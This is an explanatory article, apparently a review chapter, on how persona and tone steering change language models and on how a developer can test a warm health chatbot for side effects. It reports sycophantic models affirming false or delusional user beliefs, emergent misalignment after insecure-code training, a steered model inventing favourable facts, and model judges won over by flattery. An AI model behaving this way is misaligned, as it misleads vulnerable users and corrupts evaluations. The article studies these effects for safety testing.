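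Lu and colleagues found this pattern in all three models. Fantastical characters were at one end of the leading component, and roles such as evaluator and consultant were at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end. The leading component therefore tracks how far a model is from its default role. For their experiments, they used a closely related direction, the average for the default assistant minus the average for all fully played roles, and called it the Assistant Axis.

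The axis seems to come largely from human writing. The researchers took models that had only been pre-trained and steered them towards the assistant end. The text then more often described someone with a supportive profession, such as a therapist or consultant, and less often someone with a religious purpose.

Steering away from the assistant changed the model's identity first. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen ordinarily identified itself as a language model called Qwen. With moderate steering, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it gave its name as C-17 and mentioned praying to "the god of the code". Llama and Gemma also wrote in a mystical, theatrical style when steered hard. Identity and style therefore changed together, although the vector was supposed to measure only distance from the assistant.

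Some of this style may come from the examples, because the axis is a difference between two means, one of them taken over roles that included ghosts, bards and prophets. It could therefore have captured their way of speaking. But *Many Are My Names* provides evidence of a broader link. Some features that were mainly active in plain stories, and almost never in assistant replies, also moved a model along a similar axis. Storytelling and having a different identity apparently overlap inside the model even when nobody is playing a role.

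### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues tested longer conversations by having other language models play users for up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their default role when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Demands that the model describe its own experience, requests for a particular authorial voice, and messages disclosing emotional distress all caused this shift, so a health chatbot is most likely to change character with its most vulnerable users.

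The researchers call this persona drift, but the model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, which explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell. In one conversation, Qwen had agreed to play a broker of illegal financial information, but a series of ordinary requests for explanations moved it back towards the assistant persona. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

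Distance from the assistant made harmful answers more likely but did not determine them. Its correlation with the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons were more harmful.

Lu and colleagues then limited the movement with a method called activation capping. If $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the axis (with length 1) and $\tau$ is the lowest permitted value along it, the method computes

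$$h' = h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0).$$

Suppose $v=(1,0)$ and $\tau=3$. An activation of $(5,4)$ is above the limit and stays the same, while $(1,4)$ becomes $(3,4)$. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, the cap changes an activation only when the model has moved too far, and only enough to bring it back to the limit. It was applied in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts designed to change the persona. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. The researchers chose these settings using the same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefits of capping.

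They also replayed several troubling conversations. In one, a user who believed they had discovered a conscious AI mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality" without the cap, but hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour with it. These examples suggest that capping can help when a conversation goes wrong on its own. However, the users were simulated or played by people imitating such users, and none of the models was among the most capable of its time.

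The axis also may not always reflect the model's own identity. *Where is the Mind?* repeated one of these conversations with Qwen and applied the cap only while the model was writing. The cap kept the model's replies near the assistant end of the axis, but made almost no difference to the activations while the model processed the user's messages. During those messages, the axis seems to describe the user, so a developer who monitored every token could mistake a user's distress for drift in the model.

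Long conversations can cause other lapses that look like drift. In *ContextEcho* (2026), a short exchange that reminded a coding model of its identity and demonstrated the required format improved its compliance with other strict formats by 8.1 points. A similar exchange that did not mention identity worked just as well.

### Inferring who is speaking

All these results fit the hypothesis that a model treats any cue, in training or in a prompt, as evidence about what sort of speaker would produce the text, and then continues as that speaker would. Anthropic applies this idea to training by asking what sort of character would give a particular answer to a request.

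Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose that a model initially considers a careful programmer 100 times as likely as a saboteur. A saboteur leaves a flaw in half of all answers, and a careful programmer in one out of a hundred, so a flawed answer is 50 times as likely from a saboteur:

$$\frac{P(\text{saboteur}\mid\text{flaw})}{P(\text{careful}\mid\text{flaw})}=\frac{0.5}{0.01}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{2}.$$

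After a second flawed answer, the saboteur is 25 times as likely as the careful programmer. But if the user asked for the flaw, both would supply it, so the odds of saboteur to careful programmer stay at 1 to 100. This would explain why training on the same insecure code did no broad harm when users requested it. Anthropic expects the effects of fine-tuning to follow this pattern, though fine-tuning does not perform the calculation itself.

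If the hypothesis is right, a steering vector for tone also contains evidence about the speaker, so its side effects should depend on who normally uses that tone. Almost any speaker might use bullet points, so adding them should change little else. Archaic wording is typical of a particular period, and steering toward it could also lead the model to express that period's beliefs. Making two trait vectors perpendicular would not prevent this, which gives the developer of a health chatbot another reason to take her examples of warmth from someone who is also precise, such as an experienced nurse.

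The reason for a tone should matter too. If the system prompt asks for warmth, a warm answer is evidence of following instructions, whereas an unprompted one may suggest a speaker who wants to please. Training on warm replies should therefore harm accuracy less when the system prompt asks for warmth, unless the prompt describes an unsuitable speaker. "Write like a close friend" might do that, because most people's friends are not experts on subjects such as medication.

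### A simpler account

Some properties occur together in the training data, so learning one makes the others more likely, especially in situations that resemble the training examples. This may be enough to explain the change in character without an inferred speaker. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue for an explanation of this kind, based on similarity to the training data, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

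Researchers recorded how models represented 822 test prompts before any harmful training, and measured how far each prompt was from the average of the training examples. After training, the models' answers to more distant prompts were less evil, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content also reduced misalignment, by 52.5 percent on average. If the model had simply become an evil character, it should have been less sensitive to such details.

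They also tested whether different datasets produce misalignment along the same direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. Removing instead the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3 percent. At least in this model, the two datasets did not seem to share a misalignment direction.

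Li and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning differs from adopting a persona, because models that are only prompted to be evil don't show this dependence on distance. The table gives the correlation between distance and evil answers for each model.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Gemma 3 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.84 | −0.65 |
| Prompt to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | 0.69 | −0.66 |
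| Eight evil examples in the prompt | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The average for the evil prompt is close to zero only because the models differ so much. The prompt produced the same pattern as training in Olmo and the opposite pattern in Gemma. The comparison shows that an explicit instruction and fine-tuning often work differently. It does not rule out a persona, because people also behave differently in different situations, and a model could show a learned character mainly in contexts similar to the one where it learned it.

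Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question changed how evil the answers were. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores for the same question typically varied by more than 50 points depending on the tokens. This result is harder to explain with the speaker hypothesis, because random tokens carry no information about who is speaking. But distance from the training data did not predict the changes either, so they count against the simplest form of both accounts.

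Some results are also hard to explain by co-occurrence alone. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although training had linked the name only to a description of that behaviour. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that identical insecure-code training made some saved copies of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer, depending on when in pre-training researchers saved them. Co-occurrence therefore can't be the whole explanation, and how the model represents the text at that stage of pre-training must matter too.

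The two accounts become hard to tell apart once co-occurrence includes context. Flawed code that someone requested appears in security courses, which are usually written by helpful people, so a model could learn from co-occurrence alone that such code is harmless. Inferring a speaker would largely involve tracking which properties go together in which context. The speaker hypothesis is also hard to refute, because Anthropic attributes many mistakes a human wouldn't make to a model's limited ability to portray the character.

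For now, the speaker hypothesis is more useful for guessing what else might change along with a model's tone, and similarity to the training data is more useful for guessing where those changes will appear. A developer who trained a chatbot on sarcastic answers about parking fines could suspect, based on the speaker hypothesis, that it might also joke about paracetamol. They could then use similarity to the training data to decide to check questions about other fines before questions about medicines.

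## Checking that only the tone or persona changed

Before releasing the health chatbot she has trained on warm replies, the developer has to find out whether it became warmer, then whether anything else changed, and finally whether the warmth was the cause. She should write down what has to stay the same and how much change she will accept before testing, because once she sees the results she may be tempted to set the limit just above them. She should also run the old and new chatbots as users will meet them, with the same system prompt and any stored information about the user.

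### Did the tone change?

The most direct test is to show people the old and new answers to the same question, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which is warmer. Shi and colleagues found that people gave very different empathy scores to the same answer but mostly agreed on which of two answers was more empathetic. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people's comparisons 78 and 80 percent of the time, while the automatic warmth score that Ibrahim and colleagues used matched them only 31 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Warmth and empathy aren't quite the same, but the developer shouldn't rely on that score alone.

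A researcher can check an automatic judge by having it score the same answer on opposite criteria. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised style, has the judge score how well an answer follows a style principle and then how well it avoids it. On the benchmark's scale, the two scores should add up to about 11, and one should fall as the other rises. If a judge scores an answer 8 for being warm and also 8 for avoiding warmth, it can't measure warmth.

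The retuned chatbot should not be released if people can't reliably identify its answers as warmer than the old ones on questions that users really ask. A high score from the judge used in tuning doesn't show that the answers are warmer, because the chatbot may only have learned to open every answer with "I'm so sorry".

### Did anything else change?

For each test question, the developer lists what a correct answer must contain, such as the dose, the period and the people it applies to. The developer then checks both chatbots' written answers against the list. Multiple-choice tests can't replace this check, because their scores can stay the same while written answers get much worse.

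Some of the questions should come from upset users, because a warm chatbot's faults may appear mainly when there is someone to comfort. Others should come from happy users, because different emotions can cause different faults. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to factual questions, desperate sentences harmed medical reasoning most in two of three versions of Llama. Happy sentences did little harm to accuracy but produced the lowest, or joint lowest, rate of safe answers in every model.

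Other questions should include a false belief, such as "I think 6 grams is fine", to test whether the chatbot still corrects people. Some should include a true belief, because otherwise a chatbot that contradicted everyone would look honest. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, recommends varying the user's position and scoring agreement and correctness separately, since a model can be polite without accepting a false premise.

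In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction. Their grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 examples. They used it to test 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. Without any information about the user, the models wrongly agreed 34 percent of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14 percent when the user seemed open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the overall rate by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. A chatbot could therefore pass this test without stored information about its users and fail it once it has some.

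The developer could write six versions of each question, in which a calm or an upset user expresses no belief, a true belief or a false one. The six versions count as one question in the sample size, because a chatbot that doesn't know the limit for paracetamol will probably get all of them wrong.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose the original chatbot gets 20 percent of questions wrong and the warm one 27.4 percent, a rise equal to the average in the *Nature* study. If each chatbot answers its own set of questions, the number needed per chatbot is

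$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to the usual 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With $p_1=0.2$ and $p_2=0.274$,

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.160+0.199)}{0.074^2}\approx 514,$$

so she needs about 510 questions per chatbot.

She often needs fewer questions if she gives both chatbots the same ones, because neither can then get an easier set by luck. Let $b$ be the share of questions that only the warm chatbot gets wrong and $c$ the share that only the original gets wrong. The rise in errors is $b-c$, and the square bracket in the formula becomes $b+c-(b-c)^2$. If the two chatbots' mistakes were unrelated, the bracket would still be 0.359 and she would need just as many questions. But two versions of the same model usually fail on many of the same questions. If $b$ is 0.112 and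 $c$ is 0.038, the bracket falls to about 0.145 and she needs about 207 questions.

Her analysis has to use the pairing too. Suppose that out of 210 questions, the original gets 42 wrong and the warm chatbot 58, with 24 newly wrong and 8 newly right. McNemar's test, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, also use, needs only the 32 questions on which the results differ:

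$$\chi^2=\frac{(|24-8|-1)^2}{24+8}\approx 7.0.$$

This is well above the 5 percent threshold of 3.84. If she treated the same results as two separate samples, the difference would not be significant.

False reassurance most often comes from a small test that finds "no significant difference." Suppose a test of 100 questions finds 9 new errors and 5 new correct answers. The error rate has risen by 4 points, which isn't significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 11. She should stop the release unless the top of the interval is below the limit she set beforehand. Strict limits require many questions. If the chatbots differ on 15 percent of questions and the true change is zero, she needs about 2,900 questions for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a rise of 2 points.

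If the change makes even one answer dangerous, such as by introducing a wrong dose, the release should stop regardless of the average score. Finding no such answers in 510 questions is only modestly reassuring, because the true rate could be as high as 0.6 percent, or one answer in 170.

### A broad audit

Medical questions won't reveal a change in the chatbot's politics or its habit of flattering users. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) looked for such side effects with 17 datasets covering harmfulness, bias, hallucination, reasoning, honesty about facts, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations unnecessarily.

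They tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the methods add a direction to the activations and two remove one. The researchers steered the models to change how they handled harmful requests, to reduce hallucination or to reduce bias, then measured everything else. Their entanglement score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\right)^2},$$

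where $D$ contains the datasets outside the target area and $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$. Squaring the changes keeps rises and falls from cancelling out.

Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10 percent on this measure in Llama and about 5 percent in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 percent, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects. Steering that weakened refusals also tended to make the models more sycophantic.

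The side effects varied with the model and the method. Steering against contradictions of a source text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Two methods reduced Llama's unsupported claims by similar amounts, but one made it contradict its sources less often and the other made it do so more often. An audit of one combination of model and method therefore doesn't apply to another.

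An average can also hide a serious failure. If one of 15 scores fell by 40 points and the others stayed the same, the entanglement score would be only about 10. Siu and colleagues report losses of up to 76 percent in social behaviours. The developer should therefore set a limit for each behaviour and stop the release if any behaviour exceeds its limit.

Running 17 tests at the 5 percent level gives a 58 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Siu and colleagues corrected for this, and the developer could also repeat any failed test on new questions. The tests are also likely to miss real changes, because each social behaviour had only about 110 prompts. If the two versions differed on 15 percent of the prompts, a test would reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more.

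She should also read some of the answers. On the political questions, the steered Llama failed to choose either option 67 percent of the time, and someone who only counted the answers could mistake this for a change of opinion. The researchers instead compared the probabilities of the two options.

They didn't try to change tone in any of their experiments, and they cut written answers off after 64 tokens. The developer can reuse the audit's design but shouldn't expect the same numbers.

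### Invented facts that suit the tone

Summaries are a good test of whether steering preserves content, because anyone can compare them with the original. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) steered sentiment, readability, toxicity or topic in 13 models as they summarised conversations, news and scientific papers. Each steering vector was a difference in means, usually computed from 100 contrast pairs.

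The table shows what happened when they steered towards simpler language. GPT-5-mini rated 250 summaries from 0 to 1.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5.0 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A strength of 0.5 made the summaries as simple as they would get, with almost no loss of faithfulness or fluency. Raising it to 1.5 made them no simpler, but less faithful and much less fluent. A developer who measured only simplicity could easily have chosen 1.5.

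Steering sentiment was more likely to produce invented facts. One article described how the airline Finnair had wrongly claimed that it did not fly over Ukraine. Without steering, a small Llama model wrote in its summary that people had criticised the airline on social media. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The sentence is fluent, and only someone who had read the article would know that it was false. A health chatbot steered to be cheerful could similarly understate a drug's side effects.

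### When the judge prefers the tone

A developer who needs to grade thousands of answers will probably use a language model, and the tone of an answer can affect its grade. Zhou and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They rewrote the worse answer to be more cheerful, confident or flattering, and removed the same quality from the better one. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. The table shows how often judges that had originally chosen the better answer switched to the worse one.

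| Judge | Cheerful | Confident | Flattering or agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.6% | 17.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.3% | 35.3% | 39.7% |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.4% | 68.4% | 45.4% |

Prometheus did worst, although its developers had trained it specifically to judge. The figures overstate the bias of the better judges, because some verdicts changed from wrong to right. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude made 384 new mistakes but corrected 291 old ones, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points, while Prometheus's fell by 20.

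Formatting can have a larger effect than tone. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked five models to choose between answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models preferred the formatted version 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two human readers preferred it 57 percent of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a similar gap for sycophancy, with model judges favouring the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time and people about 50 percent.

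Grading instructions can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for social harmony, and the rubric included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A developer who asks for a general "supportiveness" score could end up with a similar rubric.

Even a small bias in the judge can hide a loss of accuracy. If the judge accepts one in ten of the warm chatbot's wrong answers but none of the original's, the warm chatbot's measured error rate falls from 27.4 to 24.7 percent. The developer would then need about 1,250 questions per chatbot, instead of 510, to detect the difference between the two chatbots' error rates.

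To test for this, she can write the same wrong answers in a warm and a neutral tone and see whether the judge accepts the warm versions more often. If it does, she could have another model reduce each answer to a plain list of claims before grading, and check that the lists are complete. She should give the judge the correct answer too, and have people check a sample of its verdicts from each chatbot.

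### Was the tone the cause?

If errors have risen too far, the developer shouldn't release the chatbot, whatever the cause. But to fix the problem she needs to know the cause, and two controls can help her find it. For a neutral control, she trains another copy of the original model on the same conversations with the same settings, but with neutral replies. For an opposite-tone control, she uses cold replies instead. Ideally, the same language model rewrites all three sets of replies, and she checks that their claims match.

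The neutral control shows how much damage the training does without the warmth. The opposite-tone control shows whether the direction of the tone change matters. The table gives made-up error rates for two cases in which the warm chatbot looks equally bad.

| Case | Original | Neutral | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training does most of the damage | 20% | 26% | 27.4% | 20% |
| Any strong tone does damage | 20% | 20% | 27.4% | 27% |

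With only the cold control, she would misread both cases. In the first, she couldn't see that cold replies had offset the damage from training, so she would blame warmth for all 7.4 points when it added only 1.4. In the second, she would blame the training itself, although training on neutral replies did no harm. With only the neutral control, she would correctly blame the warm replies in the second case, but she wouldn't know that cold ones were just as harmful.

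The dispute over warmth remains open partly because *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an early version of the *Nature* study, had a cold control but no neutral one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used both kinds of control, an opposite rubric and a neutral one, when they trained a small Llama model with an automatic judge. For each of 20 values that they expected to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, one rubric rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. After training, the models wrongly agreed with users an average of 39.9 percent of the time when the rubric rewarded the value, 36.9 percent when it rewarded the opposite, and 37.9 percent when it was neutral. Compared with the neutral rubric, rewarding the values raised the rate by about two percentage points, and rewarding their opposites lowered it by about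 one.

The neutral control can also reveal a reason to delay a release that looks safe. Suppose the warm chatbot makes as many errors as the original, but the neutral copy makes far fewer. Then the new training has improved the chatbot's knowledge, but the warm replies have cancelled the gain. If the difference in errors between the warm and neutral copies exceeds her limit, she should keep working on the warm examples.

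A clear difference between two models, each from a single training run, may not be caused by tone, because results also vary with the random seed. Asking more questions only measures the same two models more precisely, so a researcher should repeat each kind of training with several seeds before concluding that tone did or did not cause the difference.

### What each method makes easy to check and undo

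A prompt is the easiest change to inspect, because the developer can read the instruction and compare it with neutral and cold versions without training the model. Deleting the prompt restores the original behaviour in new conversations, but in an existing conversation the earlier warm replies can still influence the next one. Braun and colleagues found that prompting had almost no effect on the quality of summaries, but in small models it gave weaker control than steering.

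With steering, the developer can easily measure how side effects grow with strength. As controls, she can subtract the vector to push toward the opposite tone, or add a random vector of the same length. Setting the strength to zero restores the original model exactly. However, she needs access to the model's activations, and companies that sell the use of their models seldom provide it. Braun and colleagues got the best balance of control and quality by combining a prompt with weak steering, but a developer who does this has to test the prompt and the steering separately as well as together.

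Fine-tuning is the hardest method to check, since the new parameters don't show what else the model learned and every control needs its own training run. The reliable way to undo it is to go back to a saved copy of the original model, because further training towards a neutral tone may not restore facts the model has lost.
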